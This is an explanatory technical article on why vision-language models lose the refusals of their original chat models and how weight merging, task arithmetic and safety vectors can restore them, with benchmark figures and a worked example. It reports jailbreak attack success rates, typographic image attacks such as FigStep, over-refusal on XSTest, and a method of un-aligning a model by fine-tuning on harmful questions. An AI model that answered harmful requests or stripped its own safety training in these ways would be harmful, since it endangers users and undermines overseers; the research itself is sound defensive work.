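# Restoring refusal in vision-language models by merging them with the original chat model

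## Why does a chat model stop refusing after it learns to use images?

A vision-language model is a language model joined to an image encoder so that it can answer questions about images as well as text. Developers usually start with a text-only chat model that already follows instructions and refuses harmful requests (the original chat model), and train it further on images paired with text. This further training is called vision-language adaptation. The adapted model often answers harmful requests that the original would have refused, even when the request contains no image. Some researchers have proposed mixing the original model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, back into the adapted model, which takes less data and computing time than retraining it for safety.

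### The parts and how they are trained

Most open vision-language models have three components in a row, and *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) describes this structure formally. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of vectors. A projector, usually a small network, converts those vectors into the format the language model uses to represent words. The language backbone then takes the converted image vectors and the words of the question as one sequence and writes the answer. The backbone has the same weight layout as the original chat model, so each block of weights in one has a counterpart of the same shape in the other.

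LLaVA, an open vision-language model from 2023, set a widely copied pattern for training these parts. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, followed the recipe of its version 1.5, which has two stages:

1. Alignment, which here means fitting images to words and has nothing to do with safety. Only the projector's weights change. The encoder and the backbone stay frozen.
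2. Visual instruction tuning, on questions about images with reference answers. The encoder stays frozen, while the projector and the backbone both change.

The whole adaptation of a 7-billion-parameter model took about six hours on four H100 processors. Some earlier vision-language models kept the backbone frozen throughout, which protected its language skills but hurt visual performance, so developers moved towards training the backbone too. The encoder never gets safety training in this recipe, a weakness that *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) singles out.

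A plain-text request never passes through the encoder or the projector. So if the adapted model answers a plain-text request that the original refused, and the prompt format is the same, the cause must be the backbone's changed weights.

### Why ordinary training can wear refusal away

After pretraining, a language model continues whatever text it gets, even if it is harmful. Developers train it to refuse afterwards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the chat model is trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Direct Preference Optimization skips the second model and trains the chat model on the preferred and rejected answers. Both methods store refusal in the same weights as the model's other abilities, so later training can overwrite it.

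It does not take much. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), a paper on protecting code-writing models, reviews earlier work in which even limited fine-tuning on harmful examples substantially weakened refusal, and in which seemingly benign data also carried risks. The benign case is the puzzling one, and the training objective goes some way to explaining it. Visual instruction tuning lowers one quantity, the language-modelling loss:

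loss = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | image, question, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here y₁, y₂, … are the successive word pieces of the reference answer. The loss falls whenever the model gives that answer a higher probability. It contains no term for how the model treats harmful requests, so a weight change that improves answers about images lowers the loss regardless of its effect on refusals. The examples are also overwhelmingly questions followed by helpful answers, which probably pushes the model towards answering in general. This account is plausible, but nobody has shown that it is complete. The same review points out that a model that has stopped refusing may still recognise internally that a request is harmful, in which case the training has damaged the step from recognising harm to declining.

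### What the benchmarks measure

Papers on this topic often report two measures of safety. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, so lower is safer. The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model declines. The two do not add up to 100%, because a model that does not refuse may still give a useless or harmless answer.

The main test sets are these:

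- HarmBench contains harmful requests in plain text.
- MM-SafetyBench pairs harmful requests with images, and offers a text-only version of each for comparison.
- FigStep is a typographic attack: the harmful request appears as written words inside an image, next to an innocent-looking typed prompt.
- XSTest measures over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, with questions that merely sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process.
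- MMBench tests visual ability with four-option questions across 20 skills, from locating objects to reading social situations.
- MME does so with two-option questions, in 14 tasks of perception and reasoning.
- GQA asks about photographs, with questions that require the model to connect several objects, their properties and their positions.

### A controlled before-and-after test

*Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow* (2024) found that vision-language models are easier to jailbreak (to trick out of refusing) than the language models they are built on. It left open whether harmful material in the training data was to blame. Lee and colleagues tried to rule that out. They adapted Llama-2-Chat 7B, a chat model that Meta had trained for safety with human feedback, using a filtered version of the standard LLaVA data. They removed any example if Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, flagged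 its questions or answers, or if an image classifier flagged its picture as indecent.

Even so, the adapted model was far less safe. On harmful text requests, the average attack success rate rose from 10.4% to 54.4%. On three sets of harmful requests with images, including MM-SafetyBench and FigStep, the average was 96.2%, but there is no earlier rate to compare this with because the original model cannot take images. The average score on seven tests of general language ability, covering trivia, common sense, arithmetic and multilingual tasks, was 51.4 both before and after the training, so by these tests the training had not made the model worse at language in general.

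The text average combines two benchmarks on which attack success rose by very different amounts. On SorryBench it rose from 6.5% to 26.2%, so the adapted model still gave no harmful answer to roughly three in four requests. On WildJailbreak, which includes requests disguised to slip past refusal, it rose from 10.9% to 58.1%. The average is so close to the WildJailbreak figures that it must be weighted mostly toward that benchmark.

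Llama-2-Chat was also notoriously cautious. It refused 68.0% of the harmless questions in XSTest before adaptation and 19.6% after. A second run counts against the explanation that adaptation simply made the model less cautious overall. When Lee and colleagues adapted Vicuna 7B, a less cautious chat model also derived from Llama 2, text attack success rose from 11.6% to 58.7%, while refusals of harmless questions barely fell, from 27.3% to 25.3%.

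These findings have two limits. The "harm-free" training data passed two classifiers, but automatic filters miss some harmful content. Both chat models also come from the same 2023 family.

### Newer models

*Is Extending Modality The Right Path Towards Omni-Modality?* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to Alibaba's Qwen2 family. Zhu and colleagues ran HarmBench's text requests on published chat models and on the image or video models that other developers had made from them. The table shows their results alongside those of Lee and colleagues. Attack success rates can be compared within a row, but less reliably between the two studies, which used different requests.

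| Original chat model | Vision-language model | Text attack success before | After | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat 7B | the researchers' own | 10.4% | 54.4% | Lee and colleagues |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | the researchers' own | 11.6% | 58.7% | Lee and colleagues |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | LLaVA-1.5 7B | 24.6% | 44.4% | Zhu and colleagues |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 15.9% | 34.1% | Zhu and colleagues |
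| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | LLaVA-Video 7B | 15.9% | 36.0% | Zhu and colleagues |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | Qwen2-VL-7B | 15.9% | 11.4% | Zhu and colleagues |
| Qwen2-72B-Instruct | Qwen2-VL-72B | 1.5% | 11.2% | Zhu and colleagues |

Qwen2-VL-7B is the exception. It refuses about nine more of the 200 requests than the chat model does, a difference small enough that it is safer to read as "no loss" than as a "gain". Even that is hard to reconcile with the simple explanation that more image training means less refusal. Alibaba trained this model on more than 1.4 trillion multimodal tokens, and its weights ended up about ten times as far from the chat model's as those of the two LLaVA models in the same family. Alibaba may have included refusals in its own later training, but we can't tell from this comparison.

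Zhu and colleagues also found more damage to other abilities than Lee and colleagues had. The ability to follow precise instructions fell in every pair, and LLaVA-OneVision's score on a mathematics test dropped from 60.0% to 14.6%. In some models, lost refusals may be part of a wider loss of chat training.

By 2026, the typical open model looked better at refusing harmful text requests. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave ten recent vision-language models 472 harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench and HarmBench, each in several forms. The models refused 79.2% to 99.6% of the time when the requests were typed out with no image. The researchers did not test the chat models these were built on, so the results don't show how much refusal was lost. The requests were also relatively easy to refuse, because there was high consensus that they were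 harmful.

Further specialisation can bring the problem back. *The Forgotten Shield* (Zhao, Mou and colleagues, 2026) examined Lingshu-7B, a medical model fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which was already a vision-language model. Although the new training data were benign, Lingshu was less safe than its parent on both general and medical requests. *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that models that generate images as well as interpret them also do not reliably preserve the safety training of the language model inside them.

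### Lost text refusal and missing image refusal

The ten models that Li and colleagues tested are good at refusing harmful typed requests, but some refuse much less often when the harmful content is in a picture. The researchers showed each model harmful images with the same neutral instruction to list the steps of the activity shown. Refusal rates ranged from 10.4% to 93.4%. InternVL3.5-8B refused 92.3% of typed requests but only 57.8% of these image requests, and the reasoning version of Qwen3.5-9B dropped from 98.5% to 50.8%. The test counted only refusals, so some of the answers may have been harmless descriptions. Refusal rates were higher, between 61.7% and 100%, when the image showed the harmful request as written words.

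*MMALIGNER* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a tighter comparison, using 972 requests from MM-SafetyBench in matched versions, one as text alone and one divided between text and image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 82.0% of the text versions and 49.8% of the image versions, while LLaVA-1.5 refused 41.6% and 0.6%. Closed models showed the gap too, with GPT-5.4-mini falling from 83.0% to 57.0%. Two AI judges rated at least 97% of the unsafe pairs as having the same intent, and most of the unrefused answers from the open models engaged with the harmful request, which suggests that the gap did not arise simply because the image versions were vaguer and the models missed the point.

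A vision-language model can have two refusal problems, and fixing one may not fix the other. The first is that adapting the chat model to images damages its existing ability to refuse harmful text requests. The second is that the model doesn't refuse harmful requests made through images, which the original safety training never covered because the chat model couldn't take images as input. D'Incà and colleagues note that developers usually rely on the safety inherited from the backbone and add little safety training with images, since unsafe image data are hard to collect.

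LLaVA-1.5 has both problems, so it is hard to separate their effects in the older results. In *VLM-Guard* (2025), adding a blank image to the same harmful queries raised that model's failure rate from 15% to 34%. In the newer models Li and colleagues tested, a blank image lowered refusal by at most 7.4 percentage points, and in one case raised it by ten.

Lee and colleagues' retraining experiments separate the two problems more directly. When they mixed VLGuard, a set of safety examples with images, into the second training stage of the Llama model, attack success fell from 96.2% to 3.1% on image requests, but only from 54.4% to 44.8% on text requests. Text-only safety training, the kind an original chat model has had, did very little for images. In another model, Tulu-2-VL, training on text-only safety preferences lowered text attack success from 64.7% to 40.9%, but image attack success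 only from 95.4% to 90.8%. The two problems are not fully separate, because preference data with images lowered both rates in Tulu-2-VL, to 19.5% for text and 14.0% for images.

Researchers disagree about whether adapted models actually lack the ability to refuse harmful image requests. Zhang and colleagues argue from the models' internal states that the refusal mechanism learned from text still works after adaptation, but that harmful images mostly fail to trigger it. If so, strengthening that mechanism would help only with image requests that already come close to triggering it.

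## How is a vision-language model merged with its original chat model?

Merging moves the weights of the language backbone part of the way back towards the original chat model. It needs both sets of weights, but no training data or training run. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, merged text models on ordinary processors, without the graphics chips that training requires. The merged model is the same size as the vision-language model and answers just as fast.

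### Matching the weights

A model file is a collection of tensors, which are named blocks of numbers with fixed shapes. A merge goes through them as follows:

1. Pair every tensor in the language backbone with its counterpart in the chat model. The names may differ by a prefix, but the shapes must agree.
2. Combine each pair, number by number, with one of the formulas below.
3. Copy the image encoder and the projector from the vision-language model unchanged, since the chat model has nothing to pair with them.
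4. Copy any vocabulary entries that only the vision-language model has.
5. Reconnect the merged backbone to the encoder and projector.

In *VFA*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) followed this pattern to improve the performance of five vision-language models in languages other than English. They fine-tuned the underlying language models on multilingual text, then merged the fine-tuned models into the backbones. They merged the token embeddings, the transformer blocks (the layers that do most of the computation) and the output head, which turns the backbone's final state into a probability for each possible next token.

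Step 4 is easy to get wrong. The embedding table has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Developers may add tokens during vision-language adaptation, for example to mark where an image begins and ends, and the chat model has no rows for these. Filling the missing rows with zeros and averaging the two tables equally halves every value in the added rows, so the backbone no longer gets the image markers it learned to use. Copying the added rows unchanged avoids this. The output head can have extra rows too, and Li, Shi and colleagues left the visual embeddings out of the merge at both the input and the output. Pairing rows by token is also safer than pairing them by position, because two vocabularies can list the same tokens in different orders.

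Two models can differ in size and still have matching backbones. In *Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) merged the 11-billion-parameter Llama-3.2-Vision with an 8-billion-parameter reward model, a text model that scores answers. They merged the transformer blocks and embeddings, but kept the vision model's encoder and the adapter that feeds image information into the language model. They took the last layer from the reward model so that the merged model would produce a score instead of text. Neither of these studies measured refusal.

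The chat model also has to be the one that the vision-language model was trained from. Li, Shi and colleagues list a chat model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, as the backbone of LLaVA-NeXT-8B, but for Qwen2.5-VL-7B they list the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B, which has had no chat training. On that account, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were trained separately from the same pretrained model. Their weights can still be merged, but the difference between them reflects everything Alibaba did to either model after pretraining, not just the effect of learning to use images.

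### Interpolation

The simplest merge is a weighted average:

θ = (1 − λ) θ_VLM + λ θ_chat

θ_VLM is the backbone weights of the vision-language model, θ_chat is the matching weights of the original chat model, and λ, the anchor share, is the fraction taken from the safer chat model. Setting λ to 0 leaves the vision-language model unchanged, while setting it to 1 restores the original chat model as the backbone, attached to an image encoder it was never trained with.

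The same formula can be written in terms of the task vector, τ = θ_VLM − θ_chat, which records how far adaptation moved each weight. Substituting θ_chat + τ for θ_VLM gives:

θ = (1 − λ)(θ_chat + τ) + λ θ_chat = θ_chat + (1 − λ) τ

Interpolation shrinks the task vector by the fraction λ, the anchor share. When λ is 0.2, each weight keeps 80% of its change from adaptation. Changes that help with images and changes that damage refusal shrink by the same fraction, so the method is useful only if refusal recovers faster than visual ability fades as λ increases.

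Developers have used such merges to preserve text skills in general. *Model Merging to Maintain Language-Only Performance in Developmentally Plausible Multimodal Models* (2025) cites Aya Vision, a multilingual vision-language model whose developers merged it with a text-only model for this purpose.

If the developers used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), interpolation is even simpler. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix and learns a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices B and A, multiplied by a fixed number s:

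W_VLM = W_chat + s·BA

The correction s·BA is the task vector for that matrix, so interpolating with the chat model gives:

W = W_chat + (1 − λ)·s·BA

Anyone who has the adapter can therefore get the same result by multiplying s by 1 − λ. Multiplying both B and A by 1 − λ would instead scale the correction by (1 − λ)². Scaling the adapter moves the weights toward those of the model LoRA was applied to, so it will not bring back the chat model if that model was an earlier vision-language model.

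### Why averaging can work

Averaging the weights of two neural networks usually produces a network that doesn't work. Song and Zheng (2026) explain one reason in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*. The hidden units in a layer have no natural order, so shuffling them and rearranging the connecting weights to match doesn't change what the network computes. A network with L hidden layers of n units each has (n!)^L such arrangements. Two networks trained from different random starting points will almost certainly have different arrangements, so averaging them mixes weights that serve unrelated functions.

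Fine-tuning largely avoids this problem. The new model starts with its units in the same positions as the old model's, and training usually changes the weights too little for the units to switch roles. Models with a common starting point often show linear mode connectivity, which means the loss stays low at every point on the straight line between their weights.

The best-known early test of merging a fine-tuned model with its own starting point used CLIP, a model from OpenAI that matches images with captions. CLIP can sort images into categories that it was never specifically trained on, and it copes well with unusual images such as sketches. Fine-tuning it on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, makes it better at ImageNet and worse at the unusual images. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, averaged the weights from before and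 after fine-tuning, and called the method WiSE-FT (weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning). With the largest CLIP model they got these accuracies:

| Model | ImageNet | Average of five sets of unusual images |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Fine-tuned CLIP | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| Equal average of the two (λ = 0.5) | 86.8% | 76.9% |

The averaged model did better than both of the original models on both measures. The hope is that merging can similarly restore the refusal behavior a model lost during fine-tuning while keeping the abilities it gained.

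The analogy is imperfect, though. Both of the CLIP models being merged could do the task, since the original could already classify ImageNet photographs fairly well, whereas the original chat model can't use images at all. Wortsman and colleagues also tested only image classification and left language tasks to later work.

A mathematical bound that Song and Zheng quote shows what a common starting point does and doesn't guarantee. For an equal average of two models:

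loss(average) − ½ [loss(θ_VLM) + loss(θ_chat)] ≤ (M/8) ‖θ_VLM − θ_chat‖²

M is a limit on how sharply the loss can curve, and the double bars stand for the distance between the two sets of weights. The guarantee is tighter when the models are closer together. Qwen2-VL-7B is ten times as far from its chat model as the two LLaVA models in its family are, and because the distance is squared, its guarantee is 100 times looser if M is the same. The guarantee also only compares the merged model with the average of its parents. The chat backbone does very badly on image questions, so the merged model could be much worse at them than the vision-language model without breaking the bound. A low loss on ordinary text also doesn't show that a model refuses harmful requests.

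The distance between models' weights can be misleading in practice too. In *Teaching Time Without Losing General Retrieval*, Oyama, Lienhart and Satoh (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, a vision-language model adapted for searching videos, to distinguish clips that differ in the direction of a motion. Across 28 variants, general search ability depended on how far the model's outputs had drifted from those of the starting model, not on how far its weights had moved. Interpolating the weights of a LoRA-trained version back towards the starting model restored general search by bringing the outputs back towards the starting model's. They did not test refusal, but if refusal behaves in the same way, comparing the merged model's answers with the chat model's would be a better check than measuring the distance between their weights.

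### Trimming and dropping changes

Plain interpolation mixes every weight in the same proportion. Two popular methods, TIES and DARE, edit the task vectors before merging. Both were designed to combine several fine-tuned models, and they work differently when there is only one task vector.

Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, wanted to stop fine-tuned models from cancelling each other out. Their method has three steps:

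1. Trim: in each task vector, keep the largest changes and set the rest to zero. The default is to keep the top 20%.
2. Elect a sign: for each weight, add up the positive changes and the negative changes across all the models, and choose the direction with the larger total.
3. Merge: average only the changes that point in the chosen direction, then scale the result and add it to the starting model.

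Suppose one model raised a weight by 0.05 and another lowered it by 0.02. A plain average of the changes is +0.015, which is too small for the first model. If trimming keeps both changes, TIES discards the negative one and keeps +0.05. Trimming is possible because most changes matter little. Across eleven fine-tuned models, keeping only the largest 20% of changes worked about as well as keeping them all.

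When a vision-language model is merged only with its own chat model, there is just one task vector, so there are no conflicting signs and nothing to elect. Ratzlaff, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Training-Free Mitigation of Language Reasoning Degradation After Multimodal Instruction Tuning*, did this with LLaVA-1.6-Mistral, a vision-language model, and Mistral 7B, the text model it was built from. Only trimming and merging remained:

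θ = θ_VLM + λ · trim(θ_chat − θ_VLM)

The weights that differ most from the chat model's move towards it by the fraction λ, and the others stay where adaptation left them. (The formula in the paper's main text has the subtraction the other way round, which would push the model away from Mistral. The appendix and the results both fit the version given here.)

A TIES merge of the same two models can keep or erase the small weight changes between them, depending on which model is the base. With the chat model as the base, the trimmed merge is θ_chat + (1 − λ) · trim(θ_VLM − θ_chat), so weights that changed only slightly return to the chat model's values. Ratzlaff and colleagues chose the vision-language model as the base because they suspected that the largest changes were where language skills had suffered. The largest changes might just as well be the ones the model needs for images. The study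 measured reasoning and visual ability, not refusal, so its results don't settle which base is better for safety.

Sign election becomes relevant again if the base is the pretrained model the chat model was trained from, because the chat model and the vision-language model then each have a task vector. But if the vision-language model was built on the chat model, its task vector already includes the chat training, so simply adding the two vectors would count that training twice.

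DARE, which stands for "drop and rescale", comes from Yu and colleagues. It deletes changes at random and enlarges the survivors to compensate. With a drop rate p, each change δ becomes:

- 0, with probability p
- δ / (1 − p), with probability 1 − p

The average outcome is (1 − p) · δ / (1 − p) = δ, the original change. Each unit in a layer sums the contributions of thousands of weights, so most of the random errors cancel. *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) applies the same reasoning to the loss, which barely changes after DARE because it also depends on sums over a huge number of weights. In Yu and colleagues' tests on text models, DARE could remove 90% of the changes, and sometimes 99%, with little effect on performance.

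The cancellation works only when the changes are small. At p = 0.9, a change of 0.002 becomes either 0 or 0.02, and the standard deviation of the outcome is three times the change. Ordinary fine-tuning mostly kept changes within 0.002, where this variation does little harm. Yu and colleagues found that continued pretraining on large amounts of new text produced changes of around 0.03, and DARE stopped working. Qwen2-VL had very long multimodal training, so it may be closer to that case than to ordinary fine-tuning.

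DARE drops entries from one task vector and rescales the rest, so that another task vector interferes with it less. On average, the rescaling cancels the dropping, so DARE doesn't bring a model any closer to its anchor. Used alone, it should leave refusal roughly unchanged.

### Safety vectors

Interpolation partly reverses all the changes that adaptation made to the weights. Using a safety vector is instead an attempt to isolate the part of the weights that matters for refusal and add only that part.

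The idea builds on task arithmetic, a method of adding, subtracting and scaling task vectors that Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022). In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early text model, on toxic internet comments, computed the task vector, and subtracted it from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while the model's ability to predict ordinary text barely changed. Subtracting a random vector of the same size had no effect, so the direction of the change mattered, not just its size. GPT-2 isn't a chat model, and the test counted toxic language rather than refusals, but later researchers used a very similar method for safety. They trained a model to behave badly and then moved its weights in the opposite direction.

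Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, turned this into a repair for chat models that had lost their refusals during fine-tuning. They called it RESTA, for "restoring safety through task arithmetic". An obvious way to get a safety vector would be to subtract the model before safety training from the model after it. But methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback teach helpfulness and safety together, so the difference would contain both. They un-aligned a copy of the safe model instead:

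1. Start with an aligned chat model, in their case Llama-2-Chat 7B.
2. Fine-tune a copy of it on 100 harmful questions with compliant answers, so that it stops refusing but otherwise stays about as capable.
3. Subtract the copy from the original: δ_safe = θ_aligned − θ_unaligned.
4. Add a multiple of the result to the model that needs repair: θ = θ_damaged + γ · δ_safe. They used γ = 0.5.

They could also apply DARE, with a drop rate of 0.3, to the damaged model's task vector before step 4. The 100 questions came from CatQA, a set of harmful questions that they wrote and also used as a test, so the results on their other test sets are better evidence. They used only text models, but the same vector could be added to a vision-language model built on Llama-2-Chat, because its backbone has the same shape.

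The strength γ can't be converted into an anchor share. Interpolation with λ between 0 and 1 always keeps each weight between its values in the two models, whereas adding a safety vector moves the weights in a fixed direction by an amount set by γ, with no second model as an endpoint. Bhardwaj and colleagues reason that fine-tuning subtracted some unknown amount c of the safety vector, so adding γ of it leaves a shortfall of c − γ. If γ is larger than c, the repair overshoots, most likely causing over-refusal. A large enough γ could also damage other abilities.

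On one test, the repaired models gave harmful answers 0.65% of the time, compared with 1.51% for the original Llama-2-Chat. This would fit an overshoot, but the difference could easily be chance, since 1.51% of the test's 200 questions is only about three answers.

Zhao and colleagues adapted the method to vision-language models when they repaired the medical model Lingshu. They built the safety vector v_s from its parent, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and an un-aligned copy of that parent, so it covers a model that already handles images. Then they removed the part of it that runs along the medical task vector v_m:

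v_s⊥ = v_s − [(v_s · v_m) / ‖v_m‖²] v_m

The dot stands for multiplying the two vectors weight by weight and adding up the results. What remains is at right angles to the medical task vector, so adding it should disturb the medical training less. They scaled both vectors to length one and built each layer l of the repaired model as:

θ⁽ˡ⁾ = θ_base⁽ˡ⁾ + α⁽ˡ⁾ v_s⁽ˡ⁾ + β⁽ˡ⁾ v_m⁽ˡ⁾

Each layer has two numbers to choose. A search algorithm called CMA-ES generates sets of these numbers, scores each resulting model for safety and medical accuracy on validation questions, and then generates new sets close to the best ones. The procedure needs no conventional retraining of the merged model, but it does need these questions and many test runs.

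Interpolation moves a model only backwards along its task vector, whereas a safety vector with that direction removed moves it only at right angles to the task vector. Such a safety vector can't reverse any of the fine-tuning, so it has to restore refusal in another way. Zhao and colleagues' formula allows both kinds of change, because a smaller β⁽ˡ⁾ shrinks the medical changes in layer l just as interpolation would. Even when two changes to the weights are perpendicular, they can still affect the same behaviour in a network with many layers.

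### A worked example with four weights

This example uses a backbone with four weights. The numbers are invented, and the changes are much larger than in real fine-tuning. The anchor share is 0.5, trimming keeps the two largest changes, and γ is 0.5.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Vision-language model | 0.58 | −0.21 | 0.04 | 0.82 |
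| Task vector | +0.08 | −0.01 | −0.06 | +0.02 |
| Plain interpolation | 0.540 | −0.205 | 0.070 | 0.810 |
| Trimmed merge, vision-language model as base | 0.540 | −0.210 | 0.070 | 0.820 |
| Trimmed merge, chat model as base | 0.540 | −0.200 | 0.070 | 0.800 |
| Un-aligned copy of the chat model | 0.54 | −0.20 | −0.06 | 0.78 |
| Safety vector | −0.04 | 0.00 | +0.16 | +0.02 |
| Vision-language model plus half the safety vector | 0.560 | −0.210 | 0.120 | 0.830 |

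Plain interpolation puts every weight halfway between its values in the two models. Both trimmed merges do the same for weights 1 and 3, which changed most. For weights 2 and 4, one trimmed merge keeps the vision-language model's values and the other returns to the chat model's values.

Adding the safety vector affects each weight differently. Weight 1 moves towards the chat model's value but stops short of it. Weight 2 doesn't move, because un-aligning the copy didn't change it. Weight 3 goes from 0.04 to 0.12, past the chat model's 0.10. Weight 4 was already above the chat model's value and moves further away. No anchor share between 0 and 1 could produce the results for weights 3 and 4.

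The safety vector and the task vector also overlap. The products of their corresponding weights sum to −0.0032 + 0 − 0.0096 + 0.0004 = −0.0124. The negative sign means that adding the safety vector partly reverses the vision training. Zhao and colleagues' correction would remove this overlap.

### Behaviour need not change in step with the weights

With an anchor share of 0.5, the weights are halfway back to the chat model, but refusal may have returned completely or not at all. Suppose the model refuses a certain request only if weight 3 in the example is above 0.08. The chat model then refuses and the vision-language model doesn't. At λ = 0.5 the weight is 0.07, so the merged model still doesn't refuse. At λ = 0.7 the weight is 0.082, so it does. Real refusals depend on many weights, and different requests have different thresholds, so the refusal rate over a benchmark may rise more smoothly,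 but it need not rise linearly with λ.

Ratzlaff and colleagues' results show that scores can change unevenly as the merged weights move toward the original chat model's. On a test of school mathematics, LLaVA-1.6-Mistral scored 32.8% before merging and Mistral scored 39.5%. Moving the untrimmed weights a tenth of the way to Mistral's raised the score to 43.1%, higher than either model's, but moving them halfway gave 40.8%. Some of the visual scores had collapsed by the halfway point.

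Theory only partly explains why task arithmetic works. According to *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024), when two task vectors are added to a model, its internal features are roughly the sum of the features each vector would produce alone. But *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) reports that when researchers replaced CLIP models with purely linear approximations, adding task vectors gave significantly lower accuracy. So the technique also relies on the nonlinear parts of the network, where small weight changes can have disproportionate effects.

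Researchers therefore choose the strength of a merge by trying several values and testing each one. Li, Shi and colleagues tried four, and picked the best using a separate set of image questions in many languages. A value chosen in this way suits whatever the researchers tested, which in most of these studies was not refusal. Values are also hard to carry over from one paper to another, because the same letter can mean opposite things:

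| Study | What was merged | Anchor share (λ) in the paper's own symbols | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wortsman and colleagues | Fine-tuned CLIP with the original CLIP | 1 − α | Image classification |
| Ratzlaff and colleagues | LLaVA-1.6-Mistral with Mistral 7B | α, for the untrimmed weights | Language reasoning and visual ability |
| Li, Lin and colleagues | Llama-3.2-Vision with a text reward model | 1 − λ, for weighted averaging | Judging and ranking answers |
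| Li, Shi and colleagues | Five vision-language models with multilingual text models | 1 − α, for weighted averaging | Multilingual, visual and text ability |
| Bhardwaj and colleagues | Fine-tuned Llama-2-Chat 7B (text) with a safety vector | None; γ is the strength of the addition | Harmful answers and task performance |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B with medical and safety vectors | None; α and β are set for each layer | Safety and medical accuracy |

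## How much visual ability does merging cost?

Merging undoes some of the visual training, so a merge that restored refusal could leave the model unable to answer questions about pictures. Several teams have measured how visual ability changes as the anchor share rises. They wanted to preserve abilities such as arithmetic and multilingual chat, and none of them tested refusal, so their results show how much visual ability is lost but not how much refusal is restored.

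### Three LLaVA models and their text models

Ratzlaff and colleagues give the most detailed figures. They merged three vision-language models of about 7 billion parameters with their original text models: LLaVA-1.6-Mistral with Mistral 7B, and LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna and LLaVA-1.5 with Vicuna 1.5. They used the trimmed merge with the vision-language model as the base, so λ applies only to the weights that remained after trimming. They ran the merged backbone alone for eight language tests and reattached the image encoder for the visual tests.

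They tried anchor shares above 0.1 only with LLaVA-1.6-Mistral, because it had lost the most language ability. In the table, VizWiz consists of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs, and GSM8K is the school mathematics test mentioned earlier. The last column is a plain average of the eight language scores.

| Anchor share (λ) | GQA | MMBench | VizWiz | MME perception (out of 2,000) | GSM8K | Language average |
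|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unmerged) | 55.1% | 40.6% | 51.3% | 1,511 | 32.8% | 56.0% |
| 0.05 | 62.7% | 66.3% | 63.9% | 1,490 | 40.0% | 58.2% |
| 0.1 | 59.8% | 62.9% | 64.4% | 1,421 | 43.1% | 59.3% |
| 0.5 | 14.1% | 46.3% | 13.4% | 1,080 | 40.8% | 58.8% |
| 0.95 | 0.0% | 37.1% | 0.7% | 958 | 39.0% | 58.4% |
| Mistral 7B alone | – | – | – | – | 39.5% | 58.5% |

At λ = 0.95, every language score was within half a point of Mistral's, which supports the corrected sign in the earlier formula.

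Merging at λ = 0.1 restored most of the lost language ability and raised three of the five visual scores. At λ = 0.5, two of the visual scores had collapsed. Ratzlaff and colleagues tested nothing between 0.1 and 0.5, so the drop could begin anywhere in that range, and a developer who needs a λ of 0.2 or 0.3 can't tell from this table whether the model would keep its visual ability.

Refusal would not necessarily also be back by λ = 0.1, because the individual language tests recovered at very different rates. LLaVA-1.6-Mistral had scored below Mistral on seven of the eight tests. At λ = 0.1, the merged model had caught up on three of these, including GSM8K, and had made up between two thirds and three quarters of the loss on another three. On RACE, a reading comprehension test, it had recovered nothing at λ = 0.1 and made up most of the loss only at λ = 0.5.

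Visual training had the opposite effect on the eighth test, CommonsenseQA, which asks everyday questions such as where cars usually travel fast. It raised the score from Mistral's 66.8% to 72.2%. The merged model scored 74.0% at λ = 0.1, keeping all of that gain, but dropped to 68.5% at λ = 0.5. So one effect of the visual training disappeared with very little merging, while another was still there at λ = 0.1. The loss of refusal is also an effect of that training and could behave like either of them, so it has to be tested directly.

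### Did small merges really improve vision?

Ratzlaff and colleagues suggest that visual scores rose because the merge repaired the model's reasoning in language, which questions about images also require. That may be part of the explanation, but the unmerged model's scores were suspiciously low.

The project that built the model, LLaVA (2024), had reported 68.7% on MMBench for LLaVA-1.6-Mistral, while Ratzlaff and colleagues measured 40.6%. The same comparison for the two LLaVA-1.6 models looks like this:

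| Model and test | Unmerged, developers' result | Unmerged, Ratzlaff and colleagues | Merged at λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral, MMBench | 68.7% | 40.6% | 66.3% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral, GQA | 64.8% | 55.1% | 62.7% |
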